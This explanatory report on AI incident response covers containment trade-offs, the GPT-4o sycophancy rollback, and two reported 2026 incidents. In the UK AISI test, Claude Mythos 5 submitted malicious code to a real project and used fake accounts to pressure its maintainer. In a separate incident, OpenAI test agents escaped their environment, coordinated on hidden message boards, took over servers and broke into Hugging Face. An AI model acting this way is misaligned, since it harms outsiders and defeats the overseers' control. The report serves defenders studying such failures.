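Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles refunds, order changes and delivery questions, and it has started paying refunds that customers aren't owed. These refunds are costing the retailer $1,800 an hour. Stopping the agent would cost $5,000 an hour in lost sales and extra staff. Disabling only the refund tool would cost $600 an hour, because staff would process refunds by hand. The investigation will take 72 hours.

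| Choice | Total if the money is leaving through the refund tool | Total if it is leaving some other way |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $129,600 | $129,600 |
| Disable the refund tool | $43,200 | $172,800 |
| Stop the agent | $360,000 | $360,000 |

The last column shows the cost of a wrong diagnosis. The agent might be marking delivered parcels as lost, for instance, which causes a separate system to pay the customer. Disabling the refund tool would then add $43,200 to losses that continue anyway. If *p* is the chance that the diagnosis is wrong, the narrow measure beats doing nothing when

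43,200 + 129,600*p* < 129,600,

which means when *p* is below two thirds. The team can therefore act on a fairly weak hunch.

This threshold assumes that the team takes three days to notice that the measure has failed. If the team checks after four hours and restores the tool because the losses haven't stopped, a wrong diagnosis wastes only $2,400. The narrow measure is then worth trying if the diagnosis has at least about a 3% chance of being right. So checking early whether containment has worked can matter more than getting the diagnosis right the first time.

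On these figures, stopping the agent costs far more than the fault does, but a small chance of severe, irreversible harm can make stopping it worthwhile. Suppose the odd refunds might be a side effect of an intruder who controls the agent and is about to copy every customer's payment details. The theft would cost the retailer $30 million, and only a full stop would prevent it.

If the chance of a wrong diagnosis is 20%, disabling the refund tool has an expected cost of $69,120, before counting the possible theft. That is $290,880 less than a full stop would cost. Dividing this difference by the $30 million a theft would take gives just under 1%, so the team should stop the agent if it thinks a theft is more likely than that. A retailer that would go bankrupt after such a theft should stop at a lower probability.

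Nobody can reliably tell a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance during an overnight incident, so it is more practical to base the decision on what the agent can access. If it can read payment details or delete records, the team should stop it until someone has ruled out an intruder. The shutdown needn't last 72 hours. If the team rules out an intruder in three hours and then disables only the refund tool, the whole response costs $56,400, which is $13,200 more than disabling only that tool from the start.

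Saul recommends preparing a decision tree for each component that lists the containment options, what each would cost the business, and who can accept that cost. The retailer could let its duty engineer disable any tool or stop the agent for up to three hours, and require a director's approval for anything longer. Saul also asks teams to work out the cost of doing nothing, since they may otherwise assume that leaving the agent running costs nothing. The plan also needs a default action for when the director can't be reached.

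### Watching an attacker or cutting access

If someone has broken in, responders may learn more by watching for a while than by cutting access immediately. An attacker who loses one stolen key may switch to another that the responders don't know about, and an hour of watching might reveal both. Brennen lists the choice between "surveillance" and "interdiction" among nine topics that an organisation's AI incident policy should address.

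Letting a break-in continue in order to watch the attacker is risky. Revision 2 of NIST's SP 800-61 warned that an organisation that knowingly does this may be liable if the attacker uses its systems against others.

AI probably strengthens the case for cutting access quickly, because an attacker's agent can act faster than people can decide what to do. The NIST draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI-enabled attacks could adapt to avoid detection, and recommends blocking or isolating systems to stop the attack from spreading. CISA has also called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents, as Eddy (2026) reported on 3 December in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

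Responders have little reason to keep watching a malfunctioning system before they stop it. A faulty refund agent, unlike an intruder, has no second stolen key to get back in with, and engineers can study the fault on a copy connected to invented customer data.

Watching a real attacker seems defensible only if the attacker can't do anything irreversible, someone can cut access within seconds, and a senior person has set a time limit. With an AI agent, responders may also be able to replace its tools with dummies that report success but do nothing, so the attacker keeps giving instructions while no money leaves the company. But someone has to build the dummies beforehand, and a careful attacker may notice that the refunds never arrive.

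### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

Stopping an agent abruptly can leave other systems with incorrect or incomplete records. Suppose the refund agent pays a customer and then records the payment in the company's accounts. If an engineer stops the agent between those steps, the customer has the money but the accounts still list the refund as outstanding. When the agent restarts or an employee takes over, the customer may get a second refund.

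Software engineers have long dealt with similar problems in payment systems, and their solutions work for agents too. If each refund has its own reference number, the payment company can refuse a second refund with the same number. If the agent logs each step before and after taking it, staff can find the unfinished jobs and complete or reverse them.

The team also needs two ways to stop the agent. In an orderly stop, the agent finishes its current task and takes no new ones. This suits an agent that makes occasional, reversible mistakes. An immediate stop is better for an agent that is deleting data or following an attacker's instructions, because letting it finish its task would do more harm.

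Neither method necessarily stops everything the agent has started. It may have scheduled a job for midnight, launched other agents or left messages in a queue, so responders need to find and cancel those too. They should also revoke the agent's credentials, in case another process is using them.

In October 2026, three US agencies published guidance that addresses this problem for companies training or testing highly capable agents. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) recommends identifying in advance how an agent could persist or communicate without permission, especially by copying model weights or running a model that nobody monitors. The agencies also suggest single-use infrastructure where possible, which makes it harder for an agent to leave something behind for later. ("Super intelligence", or SI, is the term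 these agencies now use where they used to write "AI".)

### The response items in NIST's Cyber AI Profile

Megas and colleagues' Cyber AI Profile covers a wider range of organisations. It adds considerations to the outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework under three headings: protecting AI systems ("Secure"), using AI for cyber defence ("Defend"), and resisting attackers who use AI ("Thwart"). It also proposes a priority for each outcome under each heading, from 1 (highest) to 3.

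| Response item | Examples of what the draft adds for AI | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry out the plan with third parties | Coordinate with outside AI and data providers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Check and triage reports | Set criteria for validating AI incidents | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Categorise and prioritise | Create new categories for AI incidents | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Escalate | Alert human analysts if an AI misclassifies an incident | 3 | 2 | 2 |
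| Decide when to begin recovery | Define triggers for rolling back an AI component | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Find the root cause | Examine model logs and look for signs that the attacker used AI | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Record the investigation | Use the findings to improve resilience | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Preserve incident data | Keep dataset versions, model settings, inputs and outputs | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Estimate the size of the incident | Assess the data exposed and how long the model was unavailable | 3 | 3 | 2 |
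| Notify those affected | Decide which notices need human review before they go out | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Share information | Agree how to share details of AI-specific threats | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Contain the incident | Quickly disable a compromised agent's autonomy or privileges | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Remove the cause | Deal with poisoned data and vulnerable AI software | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suspending an agent's autonomy means it can no longer act on its own decisions. The refund agent could still read a complaint and draft a decision, but a person would have to make the payment. This is often better than a full stop because customers still get help. Engineers need to have built and tested this mode in advance, and there must be enough staff to handle the decisions. Responders may also need to cut off a compromised agent's access to private data, since a person who approves payments won't notice what the agent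 is reading.

The instruction to suspend autonomy appears only under Defend, so it mainly concerns AI that a company uses for its own security. Under Secure, Megas and colleagues write that containment methods stay the same, although speed makes containment more important. Responders do still isolate, revoke and disable, but they now have to apply those methods to documents, memories and tools as well as servers and accounts, so NIST would do better to put the advice on autonomy under Secure too.

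A team should not read the priorities as the order in which to act during an incident. Finding the root cause gets a 1 under all three headings, while containment gets only 2s and a 3. These numbers may partly reflect how far AI changes existing practice, since Megas and colleagues ask reviewers how AI-specific considerations should affect the priorities.

The draft dates from December 2025. It was still the latest version in mid-November 2026, when NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, the project's renamed web page, listed its status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST (2026) has promised that the next version will include more on agents and on "zero trust", an approach in which a system checks every request instead of trusting anything already inside the network. Both additions could make the advice on containment more specific.

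### Measures for developers of frontier models

A retailer can contain its own agent, but a model's developer may have to restrict a system that millions of people use. An early plan for this came from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They argued, as J-AISI later did, that tests before release will miss some dangers, and added that users may find ways to make a released model more capable. Developers should therefore prepare five kinds of restriction:

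- on users, by blocking some of them or keeping access only for an approved list
- on frequency, such as the number of prompts an hour
- on capabilities, for example by filtering outputs, limiting autonomy or preventing users from training the model further
- on uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications
- on the model as a whole, by withdrawing it, cutting the power or destroying it

O'Brien and colleagues suggest using automatic triggers when a failure moves quickly, and having people decide when the case needs careful thought or the automatic system has missed something. They use two invented cases to show how the choice of measure depends on the threat.

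In the first case, a company raises its limit on prompts per hour, and users then build agents powerful enough to run a destabilisation campaign against a small country's government. The company restores the limit for everyone except critical customers on a list it prepared earlier, such as emergency services. In the second, attackers use a rival's leaked model to write prompts that defeat a company's filters, and the company's model starts giving out instructions for making airborne rabies. The company considers keeping approved customers connected, but decides that attackers could break into their accounts, so it withdraws the model entirely.

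Withdrawing a model becomes harder as more customers depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta its Galactica model after three days, before many other products relied on either. Suddenly withdrawing a widely used model could break customers' products and, in some industries, lead to deaths. It could also drive customers to a less cautious competitor. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend fallback systems, contracts that allow the developer to impose restrictions, and a standard approach across the industry.

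Developers and governments have since adopted parts of this approach, though it is hard to know how much the paper influenced them. Many of the measures already existed in 2023. OpenAI later used one of them when it rolled back an update to GPT-4o.

Leading developers now publish frontier safety policies that describe how they will manage catastrophic risks, and rules in the EU and some US states increasingly rely on these policies. But *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Zhang and Kodama, 2025) finds that the core of these policies corresponds to the prevention and monitoring phases of China's four-phase emergency framework. The other two phases are response and recovery, so companies seem to have committed more clearly to looking for danger than to specific ways of stopping it.

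The three US agencies' October guidance comes closer to what O'Brien and colleagues wanted. The agencies ask developers to decide in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios, to automate enforcement of those responses, and to build ways to quickly block, contain or terminate an agent's activity. One of the guidance's ten practices covers mitigating and shutting down undesired activity.

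All ten are voluntary, however, and mainly for training and evaluation, whereas *Deployment corrections* is about models already released to customers. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), still lists new resources to help model developers prepare for incidents as something to explore. The common industry approach proposed in 2023 therefore seems some way off.

### Models that nobody can recall

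These restrictions work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once the developer releases the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't block those users, limit how many prompts they send or switch off their copies, and users can remove any filters that came with the model. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their proposal because the restrictions would be largely unenforceable.

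The developer can still take down the model's download page, warn users and publish a corrected version. Cloud companies that host the model can withdraw it from their customers. These steps help people who want a safer model, but they do little to stop someone who wants the dangerous one and already has a copy. The same problem arises when a thief steals or leaks the weights of a private model, so O'Brien and colleagues also urge developers to be careful about which business partners receive them.

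Open weights can make containment easier for an ordinary company. If it runs the model on its own server, it can switch to an earlier version without waiting for a supplier, and no supplier can withdraw the model. But if the model helps people make weapons, switching off the company's copy does not affect the others. The developer therefore has to look for such dangers before publishing the weights, while it can still keep the model from spreading.

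## How do they repair the system and know that the repair worked?

Containment leaves the cause in place. The retailer that disabled its refund tool still has an agent that would overpay customers if someone switched the tool back on. To recover, its engineers have to choose a repair that fits the cause, collect evidence that it worked, and put the agent back into normal use in a way they can quickly reverse.

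Microsoft divides this work into three stages. In the first hour, responders block known bad inputs, add filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they extend these measures to related cases, using automation because there may be thousands. They then spend days or weeks fixing the source of the problem, for example by adjusting the model. Microsoft treats block lists only as a stopgap. It also recommends written criteria for entering and leaving each stage. Without them, a team could easily abandon the third stage once the complaints stop.

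### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Repair | How the fault can survive |
|---|---|---|
| A bad update to a model or prompt | Roll back to the earlier version | The earlier version has the same weakness, or something else changed that day |
| A poisoned or outdated document | Delete it and rebuild the search index | Copies remain in the index, in saved answers or in another folder |
| Bad training data | Retrain from a version that predates the data | Engineers start from the affected model, or miss some of the bad data |
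| An agent with too much access | Narrow its permissions | Another tool or account still allows the same action |
| A false or malicious entry in memory | Clear the memory | The agent reads the same source again and saves the entry again |
| A leaked credential | Issue a new one and cancel the old one | The old one still works, or the thief can read the new one too |

Deleting a document from its folder may leave its text available to the chatbot, because a RAG system usually searches an index of passages copied from the documents. The shop's engineer could check for leftover text by searching the index for an unusual phrase from the Christmas promotion. She should also look for saved answers, since some systems reuse an old answer when a customer asks a familiar question.

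Retraining is the slowest repair and the hardest to check. If engineers train the affected model further on good examples, the bad behaviour may become rare without disappearing. Starting again from an older version is safer but discards everything the model learned since. Later training can also undo a repair. *Updates on AISI's work*, a list of posts by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), summarises a test of filtering dangerous material out of the training data for open-weight protein models. The filtering worked, but its effect did not necessarily last through further training. A team should therefore repeat its tests whenever anyone trains the repaired model again.

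Telling an agent with too much access to be careful is a weak repair, because the agent may misread the instruction. Responders should cancel a stolen credential at once, but if the thief still has a way in when they issue a new one, they will have to close that way in and then replace the credential again.

Several of these causes may be present together. In an emergency it makes sense to apply every plausible repair, although nobody will then know which one worked. Engineers can find out later by undoing the repairs one at a time on a copy of the system that can't reach real customers.

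### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI has described one rollback in unusual detail. On Thursday 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

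The cause lay in training. OpenAI improves its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days earlier, says only that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

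The update had passed its tests. Its scores on OpenAI's standard question sets generally looked good, and so did the results of an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time.

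Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favourable numbers, and released the update because the users in the test had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

Those users' approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other measures, and the update had trained the model partly to earn them. A model that had learned to flatter would therefore tend to do well on the test. The testers' vague unease was valuable because it was a different kind of evidence.

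OpenAI watched early use for two days and concluded by Sunday 27 April that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. The rollback finished about four days after the release was completed.

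The rollback removed the update but left in place the process that had approved it. OpenAI promised several changes to that process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only testers' judgment and the A/B test looked good.
- It would add sycophancy tests to the release process and improve its other evaluations.
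- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model before release.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

Neither account gives the rate of sycophantic answers before the update, while it was live or after the rollback. OpenAI's description of the restored version as more balanced is plausible, but that version came from the same release process and had never had to pass a sycophancy test. Restoring it was still the right first step, because it was available immediately and people had used it without a comparable outcry. A new reward scheme would have taken longer and might have failed in a new way.

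### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a fault appears once in 1,000 runs and the repair has done nothing. The chance of 1,000 clean tests in a row is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

More than a third of teams in that position would conclude that they had fixed it. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 tests with no failures. A system failing at that rate would pass that many tests in a row only about 5% of the time. In general, the number of tests needed is about three divided by the failure rate the team wants to rule out.

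The shop's engineer tested several hundred wordings of the returns question. Sixty clean tests would be enough to rule out a fault in one answer out of 20, so the engineer's tests were good evidence against a fault that common, but they were poor evidence against a fault in one out of 1,000.

If one of the 3,000 tests fails, the team can't discard it and count the rest. It would need about 4,750 tests with no more than one failure to reach the same confidence. The team should choose the number of tests before starting, because if it keeps testing until the results look good, it will eventually get good results by luck.

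All of this holds only if the tests resemble real use. Suppose the chatbot fails in 1% of conversations about gifts and never otherwise, and a tenth of customers ask about gifts. The overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, but a test set without gift questions will show no failures however many times the team runs it. Repeating one wording 3,000 times has a similar weakness, because it measures only how the chatbot handles that wording. The sample should come from recent conversations, with topics in roughly the same proportions.

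If the program or person checking the answers catches only 80% of failures, the team needs about 3,750 clean tests instead of 3,000.

It takes less work to start with the recorded requests that went wrong. If those requests used to fail one time in twenty, about 60 repeats without a failure are fairly convincing evidence that the repair works for those requests. The team should also run the same tests on an isolated copy of the unrepaired version. If that copy passes too, the tests can't detect the fault. Engineers should set aside some of the failed requests while they design the repair, because otherwise the repair may work only on the examples they looked at.

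They also need to test ordinary requests that never failed, because the repair may have broken them. A chatbot that now refuses to discuss returns will pass every test for false promises about returns, but it can't help a customer who wants to return something.

Running 3,000 tests is quick for a chatbot, but a single agent task may take hours. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running tests where the results are uncertain and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough. Such tools can save money, but ruling out a rare failure still takes many tests. Even a failure rate shown to be at most 1 in 1,000 may be too high, since a service with 10 million conversations a day could still have up to 10,000 failures a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million tests without a failure, so the remaining evidence has to come from real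 use.

### Returning to service in stages

Microsoft recommends a watch period after each stage of a repair, with written conditions for ending it. The retailer could do this with its refund agent, which handled 300 refunds an hour before the incident.

At first, the agent drafts decisions and staff make the payments. At full volume, the agent drafts 3,000 decisions in ten hours, and no money is lost on a mistake if the reviewer catches it. Checking them all at two minutes each takes 100 hours of staff time, which is expensive but probably the fastest safe way to get realistic evidence.

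The agent then pays 5% of refunds by itself, or about 360 a day, with a cap on the daily total. At that rate, it takes more than eight days to reach 3,000. If all goes well, the retailer can raise the share to 25%, which produces another 3,000 in less than two days, and then return to full service. A small shop with 30 returns questions a day would need more than three months to reach 3,000, so it should rely mainly on its tests and on someone reading the answers.

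A watch period with no reported failures is evidence that the repair worked only if somebody would notice a failure. Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so staff have to check a random sample of the refunds.

The retailer should decide when to stop again before it restarts anything, because managers will be reluctant to admit that the repair has failed. Its conditions might be:

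- If the agent takes any harmful action that nobody can reverse, or there is any sign of an intruder, the duty engineer stops it immediately.
- If three or more of the 360 daily refunds turn out to be wrong, the agent goes back to drafting. With a true rate of 1 in 1,000, that would happen on fewer than one day in a hundred.
- If the logs stop recording, the agent stops too, since an absence of recorded failures would then mean nothing.

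The retailer should also keep its manual process ready until the last watch period ends. Switching back to it immediately is much harder if the staff who ran it have moved to other jobs.

### The UK AISI incident and its replay

UK AISI, a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident during one of its own tests in July 2026. Its *Incident Report*, published that August, covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge on simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. UK AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

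In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs went beyond the test's scope. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty".

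The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers, and within an hour staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. UK AISI lists several contributing causes. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task look impossible within the rules. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where the prompt was correct.

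One agent had left public messages and accounts on GitHub that later agents found and reused, so clearing the agents' memory would not have been enough to repair the system. UK AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what remained. UK AISI also promised tighter network controls, monitoring that can block an action as it happens, and checks that each task can be solved in the intended way.

In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined what role the model itself had played. When an agent's task grows too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaces the earlier record with a summary. The UK AISI researchers recreated the summary Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code, and let the model continue from there. A simulator without internet access supplied realistic responses to the model's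 actions, so nothing it did could reach anyone.

The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In separate runs, they asked Mythos 5 whether continuing would harm a real person. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope. Yet with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

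A team that tried that last instruction as a repair could easily have believed it worked. If the model ignores the instruction 12% of the time, ten tests will all pass about 28% of the time. The result also shows why asking a model whether it understands a rule is a poor test of whether it will follow the rule during a long task.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm real people, while Claude Opus 5.5 never continued. This gap between the models' answers and their actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked just whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

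Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 other simulated security challenges, to see whether the behaviour was peculiar to one incident.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
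| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models did much better after Mythos 5, while OpenAI's did worse with each newer version. GPT-5.5's zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because a model that holds back mainly when an attack is difficult might go ahead with an easy one. Opus 5.5's zero came from 300 runs, so even at face value, its true rate could be as high as about 1%.

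The newer Anthropic models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. They suspected that someone was testing their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned this in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently credit better training, and their data support that caution. GPT-6 Astra's 32%, by contrast, might overstate what it would do on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it stated that the responses it was getting were fabricated.

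A replay is a good way to test whether a particular piece of information caused the behaviour. This one makes it hard to argue that Mythos 5 attacked simply because nobody had told it the maintainer was real. The researchers also found that the model's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often invalid, and that the invalid ones all supported continuing, a pattern they call motivated reasoning. One common argument was that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but many human programmers have such files too.

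But a replay can't show how the model came to reason that way. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded conclusions that helped to complete tasks, whether or not they were true, but acknowledge that they don't know enough about Anthropic's training to confirm this. The main replay also began when the agent was about to submit the code, so it is better evidence of why the agent continued than of why it started. The researchers had replaced misleading words in the original summary, such as "persona", with neutral ones, so the replay was not an exact copy.

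If such tests resume, the replay supports using repairs that work whatever the model does. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) likewise says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. Switching to a newer model may help, but on this evidence it doesn't justify restoring open internet access.

### Harm that a repair cannot undo

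People can still be worse off after a system is repaired. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o, but it couldn't take back several days of bad advice or know how everyone had used that advice. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had still spent time dealing with fictitious people.

Leaked data is the clearest example of harm that a repair can't fully undo. The company can close the leak, cancel any exposed passwords and tell the people affected so that they can watch for fraud, but it can't make a stranger who has read a medical record forget it. If engineers have already trained a model on the leaked data, deleting the original file won't remove the data from the model.

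The retailer can sometimes recover completed payments by asking customers to return refunds they weren't owed, though some will have spent the money and others will be angry. It may be cheaper to let small amounts go. The shop with the false promise might do best to honour it. If a tenth of its four hundred customers send something back and each parcel costs $6, honouring the promise would cost $240, probably less than disputing it.

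Responders need a list of affected people before they can do any of this, and the repair can destroy it. If an engineer deletes a bad document along with the record of who received its text, the chatbot is fixed, but responders can no longer identify the affected customers.

### What a useful review records

OpenAI's two accounts show the difference between an apology and a review. Simon Willison called the first "relatively thin" but compared the second to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality (Willison, 2025). The second account explains how OpenAI trains and tests its updates, so a reader can see where the process failed. It also admits that the company overruled people who had doubts. Reviews often omit such doubts because they embarrass whoever made the decision, but if OpenAI had left them out, it might have concluded that it needed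 only one more automatic test.

A review should record at least:

- when the harm began, when someone first noticed it, and when containment and repair took effect
- what people knew at each decision, including warnings they set aside
- which versions of the model, prompt, documents and permissions were in use, with enough detail to replay the failure
- the likely causes, how strong the evidence is for each, and which explanations the team ruled out
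- how many tests the repaired system passed, what they covered, and whether the unrepaired system failed them
- who suffered harm that remains, and what the organisation has done for them
- each change it has promised, with a person responsible and a date

It should also record what limited the damage, since that may have been luck. UK AISI credits the maintainer who rejected the code and a member of the public who opened a suspicious file only in an isolated environment. It says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. It also admits that it accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models improved.

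Finally, a review should record where the team looked for similar failures. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that UK AISI had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for behaviour it might have missed.

Such a search can miss incidents, as one by Anthropic did. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers separate cases in which Claude models got into outside systems during tests. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluator, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Because it had published the size and method of the first search, outsiders could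 see how that search had missed the fourth incident.

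## What did the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident show about response in practice?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Both companies then had to respond, Hugging Face as the victim and OpenAI as the agents' operator. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days but didn't know whose agents were behind it. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had broken into another company, although it had seen signs of trouble for seven weeks.

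### One timeline from two companies

The table combines Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, with the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The time of the last attacker action comes from Hugging Face's later forensic reconstruction, which *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes. All times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
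|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team sees an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | |
| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the message board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | |
| 5–6 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal server, and rebuild it | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board | |
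| 11–13 July | | Agents break in on Saturday; the last action that Hugging Face recovered is at 14:14 on Monday |
| 16 July | | Announces that it has detected the intrusion and removed the attacker |
| 17 July | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
| 19 July | Receives an alert at 12:03 and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacts the company | Replies that it has already replaced two of them |
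| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |

The message board was a collection of notes that agents left for one another on the server that supplied their software packages. OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study by METR and the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used the second board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

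The delays below count the break-in from 04:38 on 11 July, when an agent first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team sees the first message board | The break-in | About 46 days |
| On-call staff let the test continue | The break-in | 14 days |
| The break-in | Hugging Face detects it | Probably at least 43 hours |
| The break-in | OpenAI's alert | 8 days and 7 hours |
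| The last recovered action at Hugging Face | OpenAI's alert | 5 days and 22 hours |
| Hugging Face's announcement | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert | OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 5 hours and 34 minutes |

The figure for Hugging Face's detection is an estimate. The company said on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday at the earliest.

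OpenAI's eight-day delay might have been longer if the agents had not also attacked its own systems. The alert on 19 July concerned unusual use of accounts in OpenAI's research environment, and the company says this activity played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered the earlier break-in while investigating this later attack.

The agents also gained more access in the five and a half hours after the alert. At 14:43 they were reading 956 stored secrets, which included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By 15:59 they fully controlled one of the underlying machines, and at 16:48 they created an administrator account.

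The alert had arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. The June alert fell on a Saturday, the early July incident on a Sunday and the break-in on a Saturday. OpenAI doesn't say whether weekend staffing slowed its response. Hugging Face suggests that weekend staffing mattered in its own response, since its fixes include alerts that reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

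### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face says the agents were inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July. But its reconstruction begins about two days earlier, at 02:28 on 9 July, because it includes the agents' preparations on another company's computers. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) puts the whole campaign at five days. Someone might have caught the agents at any point in those five days, but Hugging Face could have caught them on its own systems only during the two and a half days they were there.

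OpenAI is inconsistent about when it first contained its agents. The introduction to its report gives 20 July, but its event log shows responders stopping tests on the 19th. Time zones don't explain the difference, because it was still the morning of Sunday the 19th in California. The later date may refer only to the broader measures the company took once it understood the incident.

After admitting responsibility, OpenAI also took about two weeks to say publicly when it had noticed the problem. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had found the activity internally but gave no date. Gridinsoft's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face* relays a Reuters report that the company took several days to connect its agents to the attack. OpenAI told Reuters the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a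 timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that the company gave the date, 19 July, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI therefore made the connection a week after the intrusion ended, which supports the main point of the Reuters report.

Some other details changed as the investigations continued. On 28 July, OpenAI added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, which tracks both companies' corrections, argues that dated changes like this are not a failure of public reporting. That seems right, because waiting for certainty would leave other victims uninformed, and silently editing the first account would make the delays impossible to measure.

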